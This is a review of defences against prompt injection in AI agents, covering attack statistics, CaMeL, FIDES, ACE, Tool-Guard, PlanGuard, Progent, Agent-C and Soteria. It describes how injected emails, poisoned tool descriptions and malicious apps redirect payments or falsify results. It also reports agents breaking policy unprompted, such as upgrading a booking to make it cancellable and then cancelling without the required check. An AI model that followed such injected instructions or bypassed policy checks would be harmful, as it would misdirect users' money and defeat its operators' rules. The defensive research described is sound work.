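A simple model reproduces all three figures. Suppose that the attacker never succeeds in 37% of scenarios and that each attempt in the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The attacker then succeeds in 4.7% of scenarios with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If so, more attempts of the same kind would have broken few additional scenarios. But a hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a scenario in which the attacker never succeeds from one in which it succeeds once in ten thousand tries,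 and a better attacker might break both.

Narisetty and colleagues take figures like these to show that training and screening reduce the number of incidents but do not cap it. Developers can accept this and still argue that the reduction is valuable. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 4.7%, the attacker would hijack 47 assistants on average. At 0.1%, which is Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark, the average would be one. An email that works on one copy of a model is more likely to work on the others, so the outcomes would not be independent, and the attacker might hijack no assistants on most days and a great many on one.

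### Why developers accept a defence that sometimes fails

If a user asks her assistant to find out why her electricity bill has doubled and to sort it out, the assistant can't know the steps in advance. The bill may mention a new tariff, the tariff letter may refer to an estimated meter reading, and the company's website may explain how to submit a real one. At each stage the assistant has to read something an outsider wrote and use it to decide what to do next. A defence that commits the assistant to a plan at the start would get in the way, whereas a well-trained model can adapt to what it reads and ignore an instruction that has nothing to do with the bill.

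Developers also have a precedent for tolerating attacks they can't eliminate. Fraudsters send fake invoices to companies every day, and some employees pay them. Companies respond by training staff, filtering email and requiring a second signature on large payments, and they accept some losses. Prompt injection resembles this kind of social engineering because the attacker tries to persuade a reader, and no list of forbidden phrases covers every way of doing that.

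The comparison with a company's employees has limits, because employees don't all make the same mistake at once, while every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. But a developer who finds a weakness can retrain the model and update every copy, which no company can do with its staff. The second signature works whether or not the employee was fooled, which is an argument for checks outside the model as well.

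### Can more attack training backfire?

In a November 2026 study by He and colleagues, the larger collection of attacks usually produced the weaker defence. This is a serious challenge to the developers' case, because retraining on discovered attacks is central to it. The researchers ran two programs that generate attacks, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers of attacks collected were much closer, at 1,783 and 1,671.

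The researchers then trained each model on each collection, once by fine-tuning on recorded actions and once by reinforcement learning. They tested the trained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks not used in training. The table shows the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks, and the share of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks that the agent solved without an attack. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 61.9% of the ordinary tasks and Llama-3.1-8B solved 40.2%.

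| Model and training | Hijacked, RL-Hammer data | Hijacked, PISmith data | Ordinary tasks solved, RL-Hammer data | Ordinary tasks solved, PISmith data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 15.5% | 16.5% |

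Training on PISmith's data produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap is large, and two of the others are a difference of a single task. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B. Even the worst result, 19 hijacked tasks, is therefore probably an improvement on no training. The study casts doubt on the assumption that a bigger collection of attacks makes a better defence.

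Fine-tuning gave the lowest hijacking rates for both models, but it more than halved the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B solved. Some of that model's apparent security may have come from completing fewer tasks of any kind, including injected ones.

He and colleagues attribute the weaker defence partly to repetition. Once an attack generator finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it in new wording. Both programs try to encourage variety, but they measure it in the wording rather than in the underlying trick, and RL-Hammer could meet its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick but may remain vulnerable to others.

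To test this explanation, the researchers used a language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the tricks in each collection accounted for an unseen set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stopped rising after the early stages. This suggests that both collections were repetitive, but it is weaker evidence that repetition caused the gap between the two defences.

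The proposed remedy, a system called PIPETTE, keeps the developers' approach but changes the data. It sorts successful attacks by technique and favours techniques it hasn't yet collected. During training, the agent also learns to check whether each action serves the user's request, and it gets feedback on individual parts of its output instead of one score for the whole task. According to Zorz, standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both small models. Attackers who rewrote their injections around 250 times per task still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B solved 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before training, so it did not become safer by giving up on tasks.

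## The view that the plan should be fixed before untrusted text is read

Some researchers think an agent's security should not depend on a model recognising an attack. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that catching 99% of injections is not good enough in application security, because attackers look for the other 1%. The alternative is to decide what the agent may do before it reads anything an outsider wrote. An injection may then still mislead a model, but it can't add an action, such as a payment, to the plan.

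### What cured SQL injection

The argument relies heavily on the history of SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a website visitor's text as a command. Narisetty and colleagues point out that programmers solved this with parameterized queries, not by getting better at recognising malicious text. In a parameterized query, the programmer writes the command with a gap for the visitor's text. The database works out the command's structure before filling the gap, so it can only treat that text as a value.

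This fix doesn't carry over directly to a language model, because English grammar doesn't mark where instructions stop and data begin. But the software around the model can do something similar by setting the sequence of tool calls in advance and leaving gaps for the account number and the amount.

The comparison also shows the approach's limits. A parameterized query keeps a visitor's text from being run as a command, but it doesn't stop the visitor from entering someone else's account number.

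### Two models instead of one

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the agent's work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them under variable names.

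To pay the electricity bill, the privileged model would request the emails, and the controller would fetch them and store them as `$VAR1`. The privileged model would then request the bill's details from `$VAR1`. The controller would pass the emails to the quarantined model and store its output as `$VAR2`, and the privileged model would request payment of the bill described in `$VAR2`. The privileged model would choose every step without receiving any text from the emails. Willison allowed it to receive the quarantined model's output only when software can check that output completely. For example, if the quarantined model sorts an email into one of five categories, the controller can confirm that the output is one of the five and pass it to the privileged model.

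Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build, and a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would remove its protection.

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, described another weakness. The privileged model's steps are safe, but the values that fill them come from the quarantined model, which an injection can still manipulate. If the quarantined model puts the attacker's account number in `$VAR2`, the controller pays the attacker. The researchers built a system called CaMeL to deal with this.

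### How CaMeL would pay the electricity bill

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted version of Python, before any tool runs. For the electricity bill, the program might look like this:

```
emails = read_inbox()
bill   = query_quarantined_llm(
             "Find the electricity bill in [emails]",
             output_schema=Bill)
pay(payee=bill.payee, account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
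```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and attaches tags to every value. These tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, record where the value came from and who may read it. Anyone can send email to the inbox, so the interpreter tags the emails as untrusted. The details in `bill` come from the emails and inherit the tag. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

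Suppose the tampered email contains an instruction to send money elsewhere. Only the quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email. The privileged model has already finished the program, which contains one payment. The injection can only alter the value of a variable, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) write in *CaMeLoT*.

That may be all the attacker needs. If the email has a false account number, or if the injection makes the quarantined model return one, the program runs as written and only the policy can prevent the loss. A sensible policy would allow payments only to accounts from a trusted source, such as the user's list of saved payees. This account number came from an email, so CaMeL would stop and ask the user. She would have to notice that the number was wrong, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

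If the assistant has a tool that looks up saved payees, the privileged model could write a better program that takes the account from the list and only the amount from the email. But any program that reads the amount from an emailed bill would break a stricter policy that Nikolaou and colleagues give as an example, which forbids a money transfer if untrusted data influenced the recipient or the amount. The developer has to decide how much to trust a bill, and write and maintain a policy for every tool that can do harm.

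### Which actions can occur

The security guarantee concerns the sequence of tools that the agent uses. Let $u$ be the user's request and $K$ the tool descriptions, and let $p = P(u, K)$ be the program that the privileged model writes from them. If $p(d)$ is the sequence of tools the program calls when the tools return data $d$, then every possible run belongs to the set

$$\{\,p(d) : d \in D\,\}$$

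where $D$ contains all the data the tools could return. An attacker who controls part of $d$ can influence which of these sequences occurs but can't add a new one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity, after a similar idea in conventional software security.

How much this protects the user depends on the program. If the program pays overdue bills today and schedules the rest for later, a false due date can change when a payment happens. If the user asks the assistant to pay every bill in her inbox, the program will contain a loop, and an outsider can add a payment by sending a fake bill. The policy on accounts would then be the only protection.

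The guarantee also assumes that the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated that it can fail when several agents work together, because one CaMeL agent may include untrusted text in the instructions it gives another.

### What CaMeL costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, running on OpenAI's o3, solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. The seven-point loss seems modest in exchange for a guarantee, but the loss can be much larger with a weaker model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini solved 52.6% of tasks with CaMeL and 77.2% without it. This is probably partly because the privileged model must write correct code without seeing what the data look like.

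CaMeL also needs more computation. In tests with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt. CaMeL spends the extra time writing the program, rewriting it after errors and querying the quarantined model.

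The design also works poorly for open-ended tasks, such as finding out why an electricity bill has doubled. The privileged model can write a program with several branches, but it has to specify them before the bill is read.

### Letting the agent read, at a price

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines $x$ and $y$ to produce $z$, the labels combine too:

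$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted, so $\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$. When data from several sources is combined, only people allowed to read every source may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

The planner in FIDES is a language model in an ordinary agent loop. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can query an isolated model about the contents. The policy may let the planner act on an answer as limited as yes or no, which carries at most one bit of the attacker's influence. The planner can also load the variable's full contents, but FIDES then labels the whole conversation untrusted from that point on and blocks consequential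 actions such as payments. The assistant could therefore explain the new tariff to someone who asks about her doubled bill, but it couldn't then submit a meter reading without her approval.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an undefended agent and none against FIDES. With the policy checks turned off, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following instructions inside it. The hidden variables therefore prevented most attacks, but the policy checks were needed to stop the rest.

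The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved when nobody was attacking. The last column gives the share of tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Application | Undefended agent | Same agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
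| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES lost nearly half of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking failures were by design, because some tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids when an outsider could have written the file. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or opened data it didn't need. OpenAI's o1 made fewer such mistakes and raised the share of travel tasks solved from 41% to 68%.

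Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that tables like this one make the drawbacks of a security guarantee look too large. Their paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, is a follow-up from the same group at Microsoft. They say that in practice an agent without a security guarantee has to ask a person to approve every consequential action, whereas FIDES needs approval only for actions that fail its checks. In their AgentDojo tests with o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. The ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without asking anyone, and FIDES completed 50.1%.

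A new version called PRUDENTIA raised that figure to 59.1% by telling the planner about the labels and policies, so that it could avoid opening data unnecessarily. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action.

This comparison is fair for a company that already requires approvals. Developers who rely on training and screening would let the agent act without asking for approval, and for them the relevant drawback is still the number of tasks it can no longer do.

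### When the tools themselves are hostile

CaMeL and FIDES treat tool descriptions as trusted, even when an outside company wrote them. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026) showed the risk of this by attacking IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each app in its own sealed environment. The apps can't interfere with one another directly, but one language model reads their descriptions to choose among them, and another reads their outputs to decide what to do next.

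In the researchers' example, a user wants to compare the fares of two taxi apps, one of which is malicious. They demonstrated three attacks:

- The malicious app's description made the planner leave its competitor out.
- Its output made the agent stop before calling the competitor, so the user got an error message and no fare.
- Its output made the agent report an inflated fare for the competitor.

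ACE (short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute) prevents these attacks by keeping the apps out of the planning. A language model reads only the user's request and describes hypothetical apps that could carry it out, such as a document loader and a text summariser, with a type for each input and output. It then writes the abstract plan, a short program that uses these hypothetical apps.

To make the plan concrete, a language model compares each invented app with each plausible installed app separately, so one app's description can't keep the model from choosing another. Deterministic software then analyses the finished program and rejects it if private data could reach an app that isn't cleared to receive it. For example, it rejects a plan that passes bank details to an email app cleared only for personal data. It also catches indirect leaks, such as a program whose choice of branch reveals a secret.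 If the plan passes, the software runs each app in its own container with only the permissions it needs.

Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection cases, and the attacker's app never ran. It ran three times in 2,000 trials on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. The researchers don't count these as failures, because the app's stated purpose suited the user's request and the injection played no part. But an attacker can give a malicious app a suitable description, and ACE may then choose the app because of that description.

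On InjecAgent, ACE called the app the user needed in 60% to 85% of cases, depending on the language models. On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, it got 80% to 100% of tasks right with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The matching can be expensive because it compares many pairs of apps. With 26 tools installed, a request cost up to $0.55. Li and colleagues say they can't formally guarantee the privacy analysis, because Python's behaviour is too complex.

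*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related attack in which one tool's description makes the agent misuse another tool. A poisoned description of a weather tool, for instance, could lead the agent to send money, even if the agent never uses the weather tool. The description stays in the prompt throughout the task, so it can influence every step.

Their defence, Tool-Guard, has a language model propose one tool call at a time instead of fixing a plan in advance. Language models then check whether the call fits the user's request and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list and plans again. The planner then considers the two lists separately, so a description on one list can't influence the use of a tool on the other. The suspect tool remains available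 because it may be legitimate, such as a payment tool that an attacker tried to exploit through another tool's description.

Over five runs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in an average of 10.3% of cases without a defence and 0.8% with Tool-Guard. Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long.

An experiment with GPT-4o suggests that Tool-Guard's security comes mostly from its two checks rather than from the isolation. When Shi and colleagues kept the checks but removed the separate lists, the attack success rate stayed at 2.1%, while the share of tasks solved when there was no attack fell from 72.2% to 55.7%. The isolation lets the agent recover after a check blocks something. Because language models do the checking, Tool-Guard has no guarantee like CaMeL's.

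### Checking an ordinary agent against an isolated plan

A developer who doesn't want to rebuild an agent can leave it as it is and compare its actions with a plan made in isolation. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, do this with an isolated planner, a language model that sees the user's request and the tool definitions but nothing the agent fetches. It lists the tool calls the task should need, and PlanGuard compares each call the agent proposes with the list:

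- If the tool and its arguments match an entry exactly, the call goes ahead.
- If the tool isn't on the list, PlanGuard blocks the call.
- If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the difference is harmless.

The last step is necessary because the planner and the agent may write the same date in different ways. PlanGuard blocked 27% to 38% of harmless actions with exact matching alone, but only 1.49% with the extra model.

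Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent with DeepSeek-V3.2, after telling the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output. The attack success rate fell from 72.8% to zero. This is good evidence that the list keeps out unwanted tools, but weaker evidence about altered arguments, because InjecAgent's attacks mostly try to make the agent call a tool that the user's task doesn't require. The model that judges arguments also sees the agent's reasoning, which an injection may have influenced. Gong and Deng argue that an attacker would find this hard to exploit, but they did not test PlanGuard against attacks designed to defeat it.

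### Planners that are language models

None of these systems uses a symbolic planner. A language model writes the plan, and the deterministic parts limit how untrusted text can affect that plan.

| System | What language models do | What deterministic software does | Is the plan fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Write the program; extract values from untrusted text | Runs the program, tracks sources, applies policies | Yes |
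| FIDES | Choose each step; answer questions about hidden data | Tracks labels, hides data, applies policies | No |
| ACE | Write the abstract plan; match it to installed apps | Analyses data flows, runs the plan | Yes, except for the choice of apps |
| PlanGuard | List the expected calls; run the agent; judge differing arguments | Compares calls with the list | The list is, but the agent's steps are not |
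| Tool-Guard | Choose each step; check each call | Controls which tool descriptions the planner sees | No |

Unlike a symbolic planner, CaMeL's privileged model does not work from a list of preconditions and effects, and there is no proof that its program reaches the user's goal. The program might pay last month's bill again even without an attacker. Kolluri and colleagues exclude such errors from their guarantee.

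On the other hand, a language model can plan for a request that nobody has formalised. CaMeL needs descriptions of its tools, and policies for the dangerous ones, but nobody has to define in advance what counts as a bill or what must be true before someone can pay it.

### False values inside permitted actions

Gong and Deng show a limit of PlanGuard with almost the same example as the tampered electricity bill. If a user says "Pay the bill in the email", the isolated planner can plan a payment, but it can't determine the right account number because it doesn't read the email.

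The other systems have the same gap wherever a policy lets an action use untrusted data. In FIDES, an email can make the isolated model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the user's colleague as planned. In ACE's taxi example, the malicious app returned text where the plan expected a number. ACE reported a type error for that app and still showed the competitor's fare, but a false number would have passed the type check.

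The headline results depend on whether such a case counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's checks recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with its policies on, and 14 on a stricter version that never lets the planner see untrusted data. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases by hand and counted none of them as successes. They excluded attempts that the policy had blocked, messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that only changed the text of a result. These exclusions make sense in a test of whether FIDES enforces its policies, but someone who relies on a summary may still care that an attacker rewrote it.

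## The view that every action should be checked against formal rules

An isolated planner can stop an injection from adding a payment, but it can't tell whether the account number on a bill is right, and it can make mistakes. Some researchers therefore rely mainly on a check just before each action takes effect. They write rules for what the agent may do, and a program checks every tool call against them.

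The check works the same way whatever caused the agent's error. If the bill-paying assistant proposes to pay an unverified account, it may have followed an injected instruction, copied a false number from a tampered bill, or mixed up two digits on its own. The tool call looks the same in all three cases, and a rule that requires verification blocks it.

Agents often break rules even when nobody is attacking them. *Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) describes a test in which a customer asked a simulated airline's agent, running on GPT-5.4-mini, to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation. It then cancelled both without checking whether the customer had already flown part of either trip. The benchmark gave the agent full marks because the final database was correct.

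### From symbolic planners to rules on tool calls

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early way of combining language models with formal planning. It used a classical PDDL planner to find a plan, so the plan was sound as long as the PDDL description was. But He and colleagues point out that LLM+P describes the world only with true-or-false facts, without richer types of data, and doesn't check the agent's actions as it carries them out.

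Later systems kept the formal rules but moved the check to the tool call. Developers then only have to specify which calls are acceptable and when, instead of describing the whole task as a planning problem.

### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give developers a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. A rule for the bill-paying assistant might look like this:

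```
rule @unknown_payee
trigger pay
check
    !is_saved_payee
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to make a payment and the payee is not on the user's saved list, AgentSpec pauses and asks the user. It can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider. The developer has to supply `is_saved_payee` as ordinary code, and the rule is reliable only if that code is correct.

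Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on household robots, coding agents and self-driving cars. Without rules, the household robot carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the category. Adding rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories, while the robot's completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule about pouring prevented 96 hazardous scenarios.

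The coding results show that reviewing blocked actions can be a lot of work for a person. The rules stopped 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, excluding two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the risk. The researchers then inspected the stopped programs, judged 58 harmless and let those run.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results are weak evidence of how well such rules would handle risks that nobody has described. They also showed OpenAI's o1 a tenth of the scenarios and had it write rules. On the remaining scenarios, o1's rules caught 87% of the risky code. For the robot, 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. One of o1's rules banned pouring altogether, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

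### Progent: a policy for each request

A fixed rule about sending email is hard to get right, because one task may require sending an email that would leak data in another. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a separate policy for each request. The policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to particular tools with particular arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

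In Progent, the model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions. But if the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's latest email says, the model can't tell from the request which tools the agent will need. Progent therefore lets the model revise the policy after reading tool results, which may contain an injection.

To limit the damage, a solver compares each revised policy with the old one. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. If the new policy $P'$ satisfies

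$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

it allows nothing new, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the revision is an expansion and needs approval. Suppose Alice's email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack. Permission to use Slack is an expansion. A later revision that permits Slack messages only to the user's own account is a narrowing. If one of the recent messages contains an injection and fools the model into allowing outgoing email, the solver flags that revision as another expansion.

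A narrower policy can still be wrong. If the first policy allows a payment to any account, the model might read the tampered electricity bill and restrict payments to the attacker's account. The new set of permitted calls is smaller, so the solver accepts it and the payment goes through. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs.

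On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on the tasks the agent completed. On Agent Security Bench it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools.

In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The first policy, without revisions, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. Most of the protection therefore came from a decision the model made before it read any untrusted text, as in the systems with an isolated planner. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so this review took less effort than approving every action.

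*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that adversarial text in a tool result may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the policy. Requiring a person to approve expansions guards against this only if that person is careful. The same paper notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not stop attacks on the agent's written answers. AgentDojo's standard attacks were not designed to defeat Progent, but an independent test has since used attacks that adapt to it.

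### Agent-C: rules that consult the records

Many rules depend on what happened earlier or on facts held in a database. Agent-C can check both. Its "before" rule can require that the same account was successfully verified earlier, and it can query the tools' own data. One of the retail rules requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card. In a test by Kamath and colleagues, a simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to her PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its prompt but still tried to make the refund. Agent-C compared the requested account with the shop's record of the order, which the customer couldn't change by arguing, and blocked the call.

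How Agent-C handles a blocked call depends on whether the model is open or closed. With an open model, Agent-C checks a call while the model is still generating it, and can regenerate only the faulty part, such as one argument. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C rejects the whole call and asks for another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, succeeded in 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C regenerated part of a call, compared with 36.5% when it asked for a new call. Regenerating part of a call also used fewer tokens.

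Agent-C raised average conformance to the rules from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These averages combine 165 ordinary tasks from tau-bench with 34 in which a malicious customer tries to get the agent to break the rules. On the ordinary tasks alone, GPT-5 without Agent-C followed the rules in 91.9% of retail cases and 71.3% of airline cases.

With Agent-C, GPT-5 also completed slightly more ordinary tasks within the policy, going from 71.0% to 73.6% in retail and from 38.0% to 42.8% in the airline domain. The open model Qwen3-32B gained much more, going from 25.5% to 53.3% in retail. Blocking calls can raise these scores because a task completed in breach of the policy counts as a failure. If Agent-C blocks the offending call and the agent then completes the task within the policy, the task counts as a success.

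In the retail tests with a malicious customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the attacker wanted in 29.4% of cases without Agent-C and in none with it. These attacks came from the customer, not from text planted in a tool result. Agent-C would block the same forbidden calls if an injection caused them, but every attack in this test had a goal that the policy already prohibited.

### ProbGuard: stepping in before a rule is broken

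Some harms build up through steps that are harmless on their own. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot breaks no rule when it turns on the stove or leaves to fetch a parcel, but after ten minutes a pot on the stove may already have boiled dry.

ProbGuard estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe from here on. It describes each situation by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it then estimates the probability of moving from situation $s_i$ to situation $s_j$ as

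$$\hat{P}(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times that move occurred, $n_i$ is the number of recorded moves from $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of moves that are possible from there. Adding one to each count keeps ProbGuard from treating a rare move as impossible. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next situation depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe situation, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and the robot's probability of staying safe is 0.86, it intervenes.

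For household robots, the usual intervention is a warning in the agent's prompt, which the agent can ignore. Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while task completion fell to 80% of its original level. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion further. In a driving simulator, ProbGuard predicted violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a setting with no false alarms, though the driving software was not a language model.

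ProbGuard gives weaker assurance than a rule that blocks a call. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun learned each driving model from only 30 recorded runs, far fewer than their statistical guarantee requires. The method also assumes that the agent will behave much as it did in the recordings. An injection could set off a sequence of actions absent from the recordings, and ProbGuard might then badly underestimate the danger.

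### Soteria's contracts and rules

A monitor that only blocks actions can leave an agent stuck, a problem that Sah and colleagues examine in *The Verifier Tax*. Soteria, published in November 2026 by researchers at Princeton and the data company Snowflake, tries to avoid this by giving the agent a plan that a program has already checked against the rules. A runtime monitor also checks each tool call.

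Soteria uses two kinds of specification. A tool contract concerns a single call. It has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the output: a payment tool might require a positive amount and promise to return a confirmation number. A policy rule concerns the sequence of calls. For example, the airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has flown none of its flights:

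$$\forall c{:}\mathrm{Cancel}.\ \exists c'{:}\mathrm{NoFlown}.\ \ c' \prec c \,\wedge\, c'.\mathrm{id} = c.\mathrm{id} \,\wedge\, c'.\mathrm{result} = \mathrm{true}$$

Every cancellation $c$ needs an earlier check $c'$ on the same reservation, and the check must have confirmed that no flight has been flown.

Policy rules can also restrict where a value comes from. For a refund, the rule $c'.\mathrm{result} \leadsto c.\mathrm{amount}$ requires the amount to depend on the result of an earlier reservation lookup, so the model can't make it up. To enforce this, Soteria tracks the sources of each variable, much as CaMeL does with its tags. The airline rules in the evaluation compare values directly instead of using this feature, for instance by requiring the reservation number in a cancellation to match one the agent has looked up.

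A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the written policy and the tool descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and add whatever is missing. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 rules in total. They can reuse the rules for every task in the same domain, but a rule that a program can check may still not match the policy's intent.

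### A cancellation plan that skips a check

Soteria represents a plan as a guarded transition system, a graph in which each state is a stage of the job and each arrow leads to the next stage. An arrow can carry a tool call and a guard, which is a condition that must hold before the agent follows it. A language model writes the plan in a small language that resembles Python. Here is a simplified plan for cancelling a reservation:

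| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Get the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate the hours since booking | Decide |
| Decide | None | Cancel, if 24 hours or less; otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

"Done" and "Not permitted" are end states. In this simplified example, the airline allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the customer hasn't flown any of the flights. The plan checks the time but not whether the customer has flown any of the flights.

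Before any tool runs, Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove stated properties for every possible run. It starts with the tool contracts. Let $\Sigma(s)$ describe everything known about the plan's variables at state $s$. For each call to a tool $a$ with arguments $v$ and guard $g$, Dafny must prove

$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P_a(v)$$

where $P_a$ is the tool's precondition. Dafny must also prove that the agent can't get stuck. At every state with guards $g_1, \ldots, g_n$, at least one of them has to hold:

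$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \vee \cdots \vee g_n$$

The cancellation plan passes this check, because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24.

The policy rules come last. For the proof, Soteria keeps an imaginary log of each kind of call. Let $L_C$ be the log of cancellations and $L_F$ the log of flown-status checks. At every end state, Dafny must prove that for each entry $i$ in $L_C$ there is an entry $j$ in $L_F$ such that

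$$L_F[j].\mathrm{step} < L_C[i].\mathrm{step} \,\wedge\, L_F[j].\mathrm{id} = L_C[i].\mathrm{id} \,\wedge\, L_F[j].\mathrm{result} = \mathrm{true}$$

At "Not permitted", the agent has cancelled nothing, so $L_C$ is empty and there is nothing to prove. At "Done", $L_C$ has one entry and $L_F$ has none, so no suitable $j$ exists and the proof fails. Soteria then rejects the plan and reports the broken rule to the language model.

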